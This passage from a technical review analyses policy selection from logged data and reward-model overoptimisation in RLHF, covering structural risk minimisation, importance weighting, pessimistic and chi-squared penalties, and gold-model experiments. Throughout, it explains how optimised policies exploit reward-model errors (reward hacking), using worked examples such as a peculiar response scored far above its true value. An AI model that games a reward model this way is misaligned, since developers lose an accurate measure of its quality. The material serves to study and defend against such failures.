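where Ñ is the number of artificial episodes. They compute the penalty from the right-hand side. The true complexity may be larger, in which case the penalty is too small and the promised return too high. The guarantee does not follow.

The inequality is also almost uninformative. It assumes returns between −1 and 0, so if d and the sampling term are small, the average on the right is at most about 2. Subtracting 2 leaves a lower bound on the complexity of roughly zero or less, and complexity is never negative anyway.

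An upper bound on the true complexity would be harder to obtain. If every stitched return were within d of the true return, the true complexity would exceed the complexity of the stitched returns by at most 2d. But the usual proof also assumes that every policy is evaluated on the same random inputs, whereas stitching picks different transitions for different policies.

The computed penalty may still have been useful for choosing a class. Adding policies to a class cannot lower its penalty, because the −2 is the same for every class and the rest cannot shrink. The experiments therefore test a reasonable heuristic that lacks the guarantee that motivated it.

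### Three simulated tasks

Joseph and colleagues ran the algorithm on three simulated tasks, using training data collected by a policy that acted at random. They compared the algorithm with a learner that maximises estimated return over the largest class.

In the simplest task, an agent on a line starts at position 0 and tries to stay there. At each step its position changes by its action, between −0.5 and 0.5, plus noise between −0.25 and 0.25. Policies combined four basis functions, and the five classes had weight limits of 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5. The other learner overfitted small datasets and performed badly. The SRM algorithm did better by starting with small classes, and it moved to larger ones as data accumulated.

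The second task was to balance an inverted pendulum that starts upright, with 16 basis functions and weight limits of 0 and 50. In the third, a camera had to keep watch on an intruder wandering towards a sensitive location, also with 16 basis functions but with weight limits of 0 and 0.1. In both tasks, Joseph and colleagues again report better performance with little data, followed by a switch to the larger class. They plot the results with 95% confidence intervals.

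A weight limit of 0 leaves a single policy, which always takes the action zero. Only the task on the line tested classes between this policy and the full class. In the pendulum and camera tasks, the algorithm only decided when to switch from the zero policy to the full class. The equivalent in RLHF would be a choice between the unchanged reference policy and optimisation without a KL limit. Always taking the action zero is also a reasonable default for the agent on the line and for the pendulum, since both start where they should stay. None of the three experiments compared SRM with selection on held-out episodes.

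### Penalising uncertain policies

Importance weighting is a more common way than stitching to evaluate a policy on data from another when each record contains a single decision and the system logged the probability of that decision. Suppose a website showed advert A to 90% of visitors and advert B to 10%, and half the people who see either advert click on it. To estimate the click rate of a policy that always shows B, importance weighting counts each visit with B ten times, because B was shown with probability 0.1, and ignores visits with A, because the policy would never show it. The estimate is right on average, but with 200 visits its standard error is 0.15, compared with 0.04 for a policy that always shows A.

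If a developer picks the policy with the best estimate, uncertain policies have an advantage, because they are more likely to have a large lucky error. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, correct for this by choosing the policy with the lowest value of

estimated loss + λ √(variance of the weighted losses / n),

where λ is a constant. They also cap the importance weights at a maximum M, which introduces some bias but prevents a few rare records from dominating the estimate.

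The scale of the losses matters too. If losses are zero or positive, a policy that never chooses any of the logged outputs has an estimated loss of zero, the best possible value. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore shift all losses to lie between −1 and 0, with −1 the best, so that the same policy gets the worst possible estimate. In effect, the method treats outputs that never appear in the log as bad until there is evidence about them.

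They chose the name by analogy with SRM, because both methods pick the policy with the lowest upper bound on its true loss. With probability at least 1 − γ, every policy in the class satisfies

true loss ≤ estimated loss + √(18 × variance × Q / n) + 15MQ / (n − 1).

Q is the logarithm of 10/γ times a covering number, which counts the policies in the class that a sample can distinguish. Q is the same for every policy in the class, so the algorithm can absorb it into λ. Unlike ordinary SRM, which penalises large classes, this method stays within one class and penalises policies with uncertain estimates.

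The bound is far too loose for its numerical value to be useful. Even for a class of one policy and γ = 0.05, Q is 5.3, so in the advert example, with M = 10 and 200 visits, the last term is 4.0, although losses vary over a range of only 1. The term falls below 1 only at about 800 visits. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018), a later paper that builds on the method, points out a theoretical advantage, which is that the error limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n when the variance is small enough.

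Swaminathan and Joachims tested the method on four public datasets in which each item can have several labels. They trained a logging policy on 5% of the training data, had it predict labels for the whole training set four times, and recorded only how many labels it got wrong each time. They used a quarter of the records to choose λ. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test item over ten runs.

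| Method | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| Importance weighting alone | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| With the variance penalty | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Supervised model trained on the correct labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

The penalty reduced the loss by 22% on TMC and by 0.3% to 3% on the other three datasets, and all four differences were statistically significant. With a different optimiser, the reductions ranged from 2% to 25%. On three of the datasets in the table, most of the improvement over the logging policy came from importance weighting. Swaminathan and Joachims also added a penalty on the size of the model's weights, the usual way to limit the capacity of such models, and report that their findings did not change.

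The method needs a logging policy that sometimes tries outputs other than its most likely ones. When the experimenters made the logging policy almost deterministic, the learned policy could only match the logging policy's most likely predictions. If the logging policy never produces some outputs, learning can fail even with unlimited data, and neither penalty solves this coverage problem.

### Choosing a class of treatment rules

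Economists face a similar problem when they use an experiment to decide who should receive a treatment. A policy here is a rule such as "offer training to people who earned less than $10,000 last year". Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan (2021), in *Model Selection for Treatment Choice*, apply SRM to such rules and call the method penalised welfare maximisation. Welfare is the average outcome in the population, which they estimate by importance weighting, dividing each person's outcome by the probability of the treatment that person received.

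Their starting point is a rule by Kitagawa and Tetenov that picks the policy with the highest estimated welfare in a fixed class. Regret is the welfare lost compared with the best policy in the class. Kitagawa and Tetenov proved that the expected regret is at most

C × (M/κ) × √(V/n),

where M is the range of outcomes, κ is a lower limit on the probability of either treatment, and V is the VC dimension. No method can improve on the rate √(V/n) without further assumptions, but the constant is large. The supplement to Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan's article gives a suitable C of 36.17. With treatment assigned by a near-even coin toss and V = 2, the experiment would need about 10,500 people before the bound fell below M, and regret can never exceed M anyway.

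The penalised method finds the best policy in each of a sequence of classes and chooses the class k with the highest value of

estimated welfare − capacity penalty − √(k/n).

The last term keeps the sum of the error probabilities finite when there are infinitely many classes, which Demski's score did not do. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan prove an oracle inequality for the method's expected regret.

Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan consider two penalties. One is the Rademacher penalty, which they describe in the 2018 version of their preprint as attractive in theory but impractical to compute. The other uses held-out data, which reduces the method to choosing the policy that does best on those data, apart from the small √(k/n) correction. They used the held-out penalty in their experiments, with three quarters of the data for fitting. The results are therefore evidence for choosing a policy class from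 data, but not for penalties computed from a capacity bound.

Their simulation had five covariates (measured characteristics of each person), of which only two mattered for deciding whom to treat. The classes ranged from rules that used no covariates to rules that used all five. Averaged over the sample sizes they tried, the penalised method had 19.8% less regret than the unpenalised rule with all five covariates. A planner who knew in advance to use two would have had 34% less, so the method achieved a little over half of the possible gain. In the preprint, where the random noise in the outcomes was a quarter as large, the corresponding figures were only 4% and 6%. This suggests that limiting the class helps most when outcomes are noisy.

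Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan also analysed the Job Training Partnership Act study, an American experiment that randomly made applicants eligible for job training and recorded their earnings over the next 30 months. The policies selected people by education and previous earnings, and the boundary between those selected and the rest could have more or fewer bends. As a test, they chose policies using half of the data and estimated the resulting average earnings on both halves. They also evaluated a policy of offering training at random to the same fraction of people as the penalised policy.

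| Policy | Estimate on the half used to choose it | Estimate on the other half (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | $16,522 | $16,272 (395) |
| Penalised | $16,221 | $16,402 (384) |
| Random assignment | $15,878 | $16,394 (265) |

On the first half, the unpenalised policy appeared to beat random assignment by $644 and the penalised one by $343. On the other half, these advantages fell to −$122 and $8 respectively. The penalised policy avoided some overfitting, but its $130 lead over the unpenalised one was not statistically significant (p = 0.34), and it did about as well as random assignment. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan suggest that a more flexible policy class might select people better.

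The choice of class also depended on an arbitrary decision about whether to centre the earnings data. On the full data, the method chose the second of five classes, but when Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan first subtracted the average from everyone's earnings, it chose the fourth. Subtracting a constant leaves the best policy unchanged but alters importance-weighted estimates in a finite sample, for much the same reason that Swaminathan and Joachims had to fix the scale of their losses.

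More recent work on treatment choice also penalises individual policies. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) introduces a rule that selects the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on welfare. Suppose policy A has an estimated welfare of 10 with a standard error of 4, and policy B has an estimated welfare of 9 with a standard error of 1. Subtracting two standard errors gives 2 for A and 7 for B, so the rule would choose B.

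### Observed outcomes and fitted rewards

All of this work has a correct answer or an observed outcome for each recorded decision. Demski assumes that someone supplies the right choice for every moral problem. Joseph and colleagues know the reward function and can apply it to the recorded states. Swaminathan and Joachims have the number of wrong labels, and the job-training study has people's earnings. Errors arise mainly because the sample is finite and may contain few decisions like those of the new policy.

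RLHF scores the optimised policy's responses with a fitted reward model, without observing their outcomes. Swaminathan and Joachims discuss a similar two-stage approach, which first fits a model of the feedback and then optimises against its predictions. They reject it because Beygelzimer and Langford had found that it generalises poorly.

Penalties for sampling error do little to guard against errors in a fitted reward. In the example with the peculiar response, a developer who scores the output of best-of-1,000 on 10,000 prompts gets an average proxy reward of 6.74, with a standard error of about 0.02. Subtracting two standard errors lowers the estimate only to 6.71, although the true reward averages −1.05. The penalty is so small because the reward model assigns nearly the same wrong score every time.

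Developers could in principle avoid the reward model by asking people to rate single responses and applying importance weighting to the ratings. But a response has many tokens (words or parts of words), and its weight is the product of a probability ratio for each one. If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens only 5% more likely than the old policy did, the response gets a weight of about 17,000. A few responses would then dominate the estimate, and capping the weights would discard most of the difference between the two policies.

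SRM can still use human comparisons directly, by choosing the policy that best predicts which of two existing responses people prefer. This approach is the closest to Demski's proposal. But a policy that ranks other models' responses correctly may give high probability to responses that nobody has compared. A guarantee for RLHF therefore has to bound the reward model's error on the responses that the optimised policy produces.

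## Theorems on policies optimised against a learned reward

Tang and colleagues' bound multiplies the reward model's error by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from the labelled responses. This factor can be very large even if the class contains only one or two policies, so limiting the size of the class does not by itself prevent overoptimisation.

### How the reward model's error grows

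Let μ be the distribution that supplied the labelled responses, π the optimised policy and e(y) the reward model's error on a response y. The density ratio w(y) = π(y)/μ(y) is how many times more often π produces y than μ does. Averaging over π is the same as averaging over μ with each response weighted by w, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

average of |e| under π ≤ √C × √(average of e² under μ), where C is the average of w² under μ.

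The second factor is the root-mean-square error on the labelled distribution, which more comparisons can reduce. The first factor depends only on how well the labelled responses cover the policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a version of this inequality for comparisons, which reveal only differences in reward, and call C a coverage coefficient. C is 1 if π equals μ, 2 if π drops half of μ's responses and doubles the probability of the rest, and infinite if π produces responses that μ never does.

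Let u be the fraction of responses under μ with a lower proxy reward than a given response. Best-of-N multiplies the density at u by Nu^(N − 1), so C = N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. At N = 200, C is 100, and a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.2 on the labelled distribution can have an average error of 2 on the selected responses. If the labelled responses came from the reference policy, the KL divergence of the selected responses from that policy is only 4.3 nats.

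The average error reaches this limit only if the error on each response is proportional to its density ratio. At N = 200, that means an error of 4 on the highest-scoring response, 0.5 at the 99th percentile and almost zero at the median. In the earlier example with independent errors, the winner of best-of-100 had an average error of 1.8, against a limit of 7.1. With the peculiar response added, the winner of best-of-1,000 had an average error of 7.8, against a limit of 24.

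Now suppose that training picks the policy π̂ with the highest proxy reward in the class, and compare it with any other policy π* in the class. Since π̂ has at least as high a proxy reward, its true reward can fall short only through errors on one policy or the other:

true reward of π* − true reward of π̂ ≤ (√C(π*) + √C(π̂)) × root-mean-square error.

An analyst can choose a well-covered comparison policy π*, but π̂ comes from training, which tends to select policies that the reward model overrates. Without further restrictions, the guarantee has to use the largest C of any policy in the class. The number of policies in the class does not appear in this bound.

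### A class of two policies

Suppose a class contains two policies. Policy A generates responses from the labelled distribution. Policy B always gives one unusual kind of response, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of that distribution. The reward model correctly scores ordinary responses at 0.5, but it gives the unusual kind a proxy reward of 1 when its true reward is 0.

A developer with 300 comparisons has 600 labelled responses, and there is a 55% chance that none of them is of the peculiar kind. In that case, a reward model that scores the peculiar kind 0 fits the comparisons exactly as well as one that scores it 1. There is also a 33% chance that exactly one such response appears, in which case the reward model learns about the kind from a single human judgement. The developer would need about 1,500 comparisons to bring the chance of seeing no such response below 5%.

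The finite-class penalty for two policies, 300 comparisons and δ = 0.05 is only 0.08. Subtracting it from the proxy rewards leaves 0.92 for B and 0.42 for A, so the developer picks B, whose true reward is 0. Nesting the classes does not help, because if the first class contains only A and the second contains both, admitting B raises the penalty by less than 0.01. A finer measure of capacity does not help either, because the class containing only B has a Rademacher complexity of zero. If the developer holds out 60 of the comparisons, the held-out set has only an 11% chance of including the peculiar kind.

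The density-ratio bound does reflect the problem. The reward model's root-mean-square error on the labelled distribution is √(1/1,000), or about 0.032, and C for policy B is 1,000. The bound is therefore √(1/1,000) × √1,000 = 1, which is exactly the reward model's error on B.

A defender of SRM can reply that the developer applied the bound to the wrong distribution. Importance weighting would correct for this, but a weighted loss under B can be up to 1,000 times as large as an unweighted one. The penalty for B then becomes 78 on a scale from 0 to 1, so SRM correctly does not select B. However, the guarantee is also lost for far milder policies. With 300 comparisons, the penalty exceeds the whole range of rewards as soon as a policy makes any response 13 times more likely. Using the variance of the weighted losses instead of their range reduces the penalty for B, but its leading term is still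 about 5.

Weighting comparisons is even harder than weighting single responses, because a pair's weight is the product of two density ratios. Under policy B, only comparisons between two peculiar responses have nonzero weight. These make up one in a million comparisons in the labelled distribution, and each has a weight of a million.

### Retraining the reward model

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use importance weights to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. They argue that standard RLHF can go wrong even with unlimited comparisons. If the reward class does not contain the true reward, the best-fitting reward model depends on how the responses are weighted, so a model fitted to the reference policy's responses is generally not the best fit for a later policy. Refitting to the same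 comparisons with new weights moves the fit towards the current policy without new labels.

Their theorem bounds how much higher the loss of the refitted model is, on pairs from the current policy, than that of the best model in the reward class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is at most

4WR + WL√(2 ln(2/δ)/n),

where W is the largest weight of any pair, R is the Rademacher complexity of the reward differences and L is the largest possible loss. For the linear reward model in the earlier example, with 2,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.31 when W = 1. A policy that drops half of the responses and doubles the rest has pair weights of up to 4, which raises the bound to 1.23. A model that scores all responses alike has a loss of 0.69, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful even for this small change.

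In practice, Ackermann and colleagues reduce the variance of the weights by raising each one to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They retrain only once every 100,000 training samples, and each time they reset the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy.

On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, a larger reward model stood in for human judgement. Ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and PPO with two rounds of retraining beat them 73.6% of the time, averaged over three random seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rates were 57.0% and 70.4%.

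Most of the gain may come from the new KL penalty. In a separate test with one seed, PPO scored 59.6%. Resetting the KL penalty without retraining the reward model raised this to 67.5%. One round of retraining raised it to 68.6%, and two rounds to 71.7%. The method still beat PPO with fewer comparisons. But when comparisons were few, methods that fit the policy directly to them, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), did better than those that optimise against a reward model.

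### Can any method choose the class optimally?

For ordinary prediction, the oracle inequality guarantees that SRM does almost as well as if the best class were known in advance. In *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization*, Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2021) asked whether any method can achieve the same when using recorded data to choose a policy.

Each record in their setting contains a situation, an action and a noisy reward. The learner has several classes of reward model, each of which predicts the reward from a weighted sum of d features. Within a class, it fits the weights, lowers each action's predicted reward according to how uncertain the prediction is, and takes the action with the highest result. Lee and colleagues prove that the regret of this policy against a comparison policy π is at most of the order of

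approximation error + √(d/n) × coverage.

The approximation error measures how badly the best weights in the class predict the rewards of the two policies. The factor √(d/n) is the statistical complexity of the class. The coverage term measures how far the features of π's actions lie from those in the data, and it grows as coverage worsens. If the features only indicate which action the learner took, and π always takes action a, the coverage term is √(n/nₐ), where nₐ is the number of records with that action. The second part of the bound then becomes √(d/nₐ), so records of other actions do not reduce it, however many there are.

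Lee and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, achieve the lowest such bound among all the classes, even if the classes are nested. For any factor, there are classes and data for which every method's expected regret is at least that factor times the lowest bound.

The proof needs only two actions. Suppose the data contain a million records of action 1 and 100 records of action 2, and the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1. There are two possible worlds.

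| | Mean reward of action 1 | Mean reward of action 2 | Best action | Class with a small bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 1 | Large |
| World 2 | −0.05 | 0 | 2 | Small |

The large class has a feature for each action, so it is correct in both worlds. The small class has a feature only for action 1, so it predicts a reward of 0 for action 2, which is correct only in world 2. In world 1, the bound for the large class is about 0.0014, because the best action has a million records. In world 2, the bound for the small class is at most 0.001, because the class has no approximation error and nothing to estimate about action 2.

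A real learner does not know which world it is in. The average reward over the 100 records of action 2 has a standard error of 0.1, and the two worlds differ by only 0.1. By a standard argument about distinguishing two hypotheses, every method has an expected regret of at least 0.0125 in one of the worlds, which is about nine times the ideal bound. The ratio grows with the square root of the imbalance between the two actions.

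The theorem rules out a general guarantee like the one SRM offers in ordinary prediction, but it does not imply that choosing a class from data is useless. The ideal is demanding, since knowing which class is correct amounts to knowing the reward of an action that the data hardly cover, and the absolute loss from the wrong action in the example is only 0.05. Lee and colleagues also point out that the theorem need not apply to every collection of classes. In RLHF, the learner has less information for choosing a class because it receives comparisons rather than rewards.

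Lee and colleagues show that a method can balance any two of the three sources of error (approximation, complexity and coverage) if it neglects the third. If every class contains the true reward, there is no approximation error. The learner can then compute a pessimistic reward for every combination of action and class and take the action with the highest one. This achieves nearly the best available balance of complexity and coverage. But if some classes don't contain the true reward, their approximation errors add up in the bound, so a single bad class can make the bound loose.

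If the learner accepts a guarantee based on the worst-covered policy, it can balance approximation error against complexity. It can do this by choosing the class with the lowest prediction error on held-out data. Another method, based on the SLOPE estimator, computes a confidence interval for each policy's reward under every class. For each policy, it uses the estimate from the smallest class whose interval shares a common point with the intervals of all larger classes, and then it picks the policy with the highest estimated reward. Ignoring complexity makes the problem trivial, because the learner can use the largest class.

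A developer needs to account for complexity when comparisons are few, and for approximation error when they suspect that the reward model is too simple. Ordinary SRM does not account for coverage, but it can still work well when the data cover all the actions. In a simulation with ten actions, the true reward depended on 30 features and the classes used between 15 and 100. Selection on held-out data and SLOPE both eventually matched the best class, and held-out selection did better when data were scarce. But neither method would have helped in the two-policy example, where the data contain nothing about the responses that matter.

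### Penalising each policy for its own uncertainty

Pessimistic methods penalise each policy for the uncertainty of its estimated reward, as Swaminathan and Joachims did for observed outcomes. In 2023 Zhu and colleagues proposed a method for comparisons, called pessimistic maximum likelihood, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

1. Fit the weights to the comparisons in the usual way.
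2. Find all other weights that fit the comparisons nearly as well.
3. Score each policy by the lowest average reward that any of these weights gives it, relative to a baseline policy.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Suppose the two responses in a labelled pair often differ in length but rarely in their use of citations, so that the average squared difference is 1 for length and 0.01 for citations. The penalty for adding a unit of citations is then ten times the penalty for adding a unit of length. In the two-policy example, if no comparison involves the peculiar kind, some well-fitting reward model gives it a score of 0, and the method keeps policy A. It would do the same even if people liked the peculiar kind best, so the method gains safety by missing some improvements.

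According to Huang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues' method falls short of a comparison policy by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The constant of proportionality depends on the number of features and on how well the data cover that one policy. The corresponding guarantees for PPO and DPO depend on the policy that the data cover worst. If the reference policy supplied the labelled responses, the data cover it perfectly, so a pessimistic method should never end up much worse than its starting point.

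This protection covers only errors that some reward model in the class could reveal. Suppose a linear reward model, fitted to answers of 100 to 300 words, awards one point for every extra 100 words, with a standard error of 0.1. It scores a 1,000-word answer 8 points above a 200-word one, and subtracting two standard errors reduces that difference by only 1.6 points. If people start to dislike extra length beyond 400 words, no linear model can represent this, and the method will still favour answers that are far too long. Consistently wrong labels cause the same kind of failure.

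### Optimising against an adversarial reward model

The set of well-fitting reward models is hard to compute for a neural network. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace it with an adversary that chooses a reward model for each policy. The adversary minimises the sum of the loss on the comparisons and η times the policy's advantage over a baseline policy. This favours reward models that fit the comparisons well but give the policy a low reward relative to the baseline. The developer then chooses the policy for which the minimised sum is highest.

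For a finite reward class of M models that contains the true reward, and with the baseline policy as the source of the labelled responses, their theorem implies a shortfall of at most

[√6 (1 + e^R)² (C + 1) √(ln(M/δ)) + 4 KL] / (4√n).

Here rewards lie between 0 and R, and both C and KL refer only to the comparison policy. If M = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and the comparison policy quadruples the probability of a quarter of the responses, which gives C = 4, the bound falls below the full range of rewards only at about 18,000 comparisons for R = 1 and about 2 million for R = 3. The exponential factor arises because, under the Bradley-Terry model, if one response wins nearly every time, further comparisons reveal little about how much better it is. When comparisons are scarce, the theorem supports the form of the method but does not guarantee anything about its results.

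To make the method practical, Liu and colleagues show that under certain conditions it reduces to the DPO loss plus a term that rewards the policy for imitating a baseline, for example the preferred responses in the data. If the data consist of one comparison in which response a beat response b, DPO alone drives the probability of b to zero but does not determine how the remaining probability divides between a and a third response c that nobody has compared. The imitation term assigns it to a.

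They tested this combination, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), on two language models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the RPO version to the DPO version in 56% of 150 test cases for one model and 54% for the other. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so neither is distinguishable from an even split. On AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, RPO scored 23.3% against DPO's 21.2% for the first model and 15.5% against 15.4% for the second.

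These experiments have no known true reward. Liu and colleagues instead used a fall in the probability of the preferred responses during training as a sign of overoptimisation, and RPO reduced this fall. But the imitation term directly rewards a high probability for those same responses, so the improvement is weak evidence of less overoptimisation. The conditions for the simplified loss include a form of convexity, which roughly requires the reward class to contain suitable mixtures of its members. Huang and colleagues argue that language models do not satisfy such conditions, and prove that this kind of loss can fail without them.

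### Replacing the KL penalty

Huang and colleagues instead change the penalty, because KL divergence is a poor guide to the coverage coefficient C. The earlier policy that drops half of the responses and doubles the probability of the rest has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats and C = 2. Another policy follows the reference policy 90% of the time and otherwise gives the kind of response that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 times. Its KL divergence is 0.37 nats, but its C is 11. A KL penalty is therefore smaller for the second policy, although the reward model's error can grow more on it.

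Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence as half the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy. If that policy supplied the labelled responses, the divergence equals (C − 1)/2, so penalising it directly penalises poor coverage. Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimisation, combines this penalty with the KL penalty. It requires only a small change to DPO's code, which replaces ln w with w + ln w for each response and caps extreme values.

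With rewards between 0 and R and a penalty coefficient β, the optimised policy's density ratios can reach about e^(R/β) under a KL penalty, but only about 1 + R/β under the combined penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.06, these limits are about 17 million and 18, respectively.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt that has four possible responses. The reference policy gives a safe response half the time, two rare responses with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons, and a worthless response otherwise. The safe response has a reward of 0.5. One of the rare responses has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the reward class allows either assignment. With 300 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The developer then cannot tell from the comparisons which assignment is correct, and may end up with the wrong one.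 The table follows from their formulas for this unlucky case.

| β | Probability of the bad rare response, KL penalty | True reward, KL penalty | Probability of the bad rare response, combined penalty | True reward, combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.175 | 5% | 0.45 | 0.6% | 0.41 |
| 0.06 | 93% | 0.03 | 1.5% | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.00 | 8% | 0.46 |

Training with a KL penalty of β = 0.06 produces a policy far worse than the reference policy, which has a true reward of 0.25. A β near 0.175 works well in this example, but a developer who does not know the true rewards has no obvious way to find that value. The combined penalty works over a much wider range. Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate construction in which no value of β makes DPO competitive.

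Their main theorem assumes that the policy class Π contains the best policy under the combined penalty. For a suitable β, the shortfall against any comparison policy is then at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C ln(|Π|/δ) / n),

where C again belongs to the comparison policy and V limits the range of rewards that policies in the class can imply. The bound contains the finite-class penalty from SRM, √(ln(|Π|/δ)/n), multiplied by the square root of C. Both the size of the class and its coverage matter, and neither can stand in for the other.

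The best β depends on the coverage of the comparison policy. A developer who does not know this coverage can set β in proportion to √(ln(|Π|/δ)/n), but the bound then contains C instead of √C. This comes close to what Demski wanted, because the penalty becomes stronger and the policy stays nearer to the reference when there are fewer comparisons or the class is larger. Unlike SRM, the rule penalises each policy according to its coverage, so it would penalise policy B in the two-policy example far more than policy A.

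Huang and colleagues do not know how to find the best β from the data, because it depends on the unknown true rewards and coverage of the policies. Lee and colleagues identified a similar difficulty. The guarantee also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be cyclic, so that people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no method can have a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of the comparison policy.

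### Ensembles and cautious starting points

A simpler way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and measure how much they disagree. A pessimistic developer can then use the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. However, the models may share an error. If three models score the peculiar response from the earlier best-of-N example at 7, 8 and 9, the average minus two standard deviations is 6, which still beats the typical winner among 1,000 ordinary responses. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of their paper that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

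Another precaution is to begin with a policy that earlier training has kept close to the reference policy. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that this can backfire. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three strengths of the KL penalty, then optimised each version on school mathematics against the average score of three smaller reward models. The true reward was the share of correct answers. Their measure of damage adds up the periods in which the proxy reward exceeded the true reward, each taken relative to its starting value. The total was 31 for the weakest penalty, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the strongest.

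The evidence is weak. Three unrelated numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The measure excludes periods in which the true reward was ahead, which made up most of the run. For the version with the weakest penalty, the gap reached −3 million, probably because the calculation divides by a starting accuracy close to zero. The second-stage KL penalty also rose with the first-stage penalty, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of a cautious start.

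Sahoo and colleagues attribute the result to a loss of variety in the cautious policies' responses. However, the three versions had almost the same entropy, a measure of that variety, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in their appendix also implies that a stronger penalty increases entropy, the opposite of what they set out to show. The experiment also did not test pessimism about the reward, because the policies maximised the ensemble's average score and ignored disagreement among its members.

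A cautious start could still fail. The density-ratio bound depends on how well the reward model's training data cover the policy, and closeness to the reference policy ensures good coverage only if the reference policy matches those data. Sahoo and colleagues trained the reward models on general chat data and used them to score solutions to mathematics problems, so those data may have covered the prompts poorly for all three policies.

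## Experiments in which the true reward is known

The theorems explain how overoptimisation can arise, but their constants are too large for us to predict when it will. Measuring overoptimisation requires the true reward of far more responses than people could judge. Most experiments therefore use a second reward model in place of people and treat its scores as the true reward.

### A gold model in place of human judges

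Later experiments mostly follow the design of Gao and colleagues, which has four steps:

1. Fix a large reward model, the gold model, and define its score as the true reward.
2. Draw pairs of responses from the reference policy and let the gold model label the better one in each pair.
3. Fit a smaller reward model to these comparisons. Its score is the proxy reward.
4. Optimise against the proxy reward, and record both rewards as the KL divergence from the reference policy grows.

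Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and the smaller reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons and held out 10% for testing.

The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the design cannot show what happens when people's labels are systematically wrong. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation and mention labellers who choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Flipping some labels at random does not imitate systematic errors.

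The two reward models may also share mistakes, especially if they come from the same family of language models. If both overrate some kind of response, a policy that produces more of it will appear to improve. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies and used a gold model trained on Reddit votes. In one of their better-scoring runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. In two settings, they had a different model compare stories from runs the gold model had rated higher with stories from runs it had rated lower. The stories from the higher-rated runs won 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split.

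### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves describe the true reward. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The gain in true reward is approximately

best-of-N: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The true reward under best-of-N peaks at d = a/(2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the peak is at 4 nats, or N = 147, and the whole gain is gone by 16 nats. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls more gently. It returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the best divergence, compared with four times for best-of-N.

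Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using values of N up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. The curve then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the true reward and to damage it. A KL budget that suits best-of-N may therefore be far too tight for reinforcement learning. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted the true reward against the proxy reward.

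In their interpretation, selection on independent errors lowers a, and poor coverage is mostly responsible for b.

### Why parameter counts are a poor guide to capacity

Optimising against a reward model trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons brought little improvement, whatever the model's size. Training for longer on the same data made little difference. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Above the 2,000-comparison threshold, more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect.

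Larger reward models achieved higher true rewards from the same comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with a capacity penalty based on the number of parameters. With 90,000 comparisons for training, even the smallest model had 33 parameters per comparison, and the largest had about 33,000. A penalty that grows with the parameter count would favour the smallest model and give no guarantee for any of them. The 2,000-comparison threshold was not much lower for larger models, but Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of their other internal findings.

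Policy size made little difference to overoptimisation. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. The larger policy started from a higher true reward and gained less. If parameter count measured the capacity relevant to overoptimisation, the larger policy should have exploited the reward model more.

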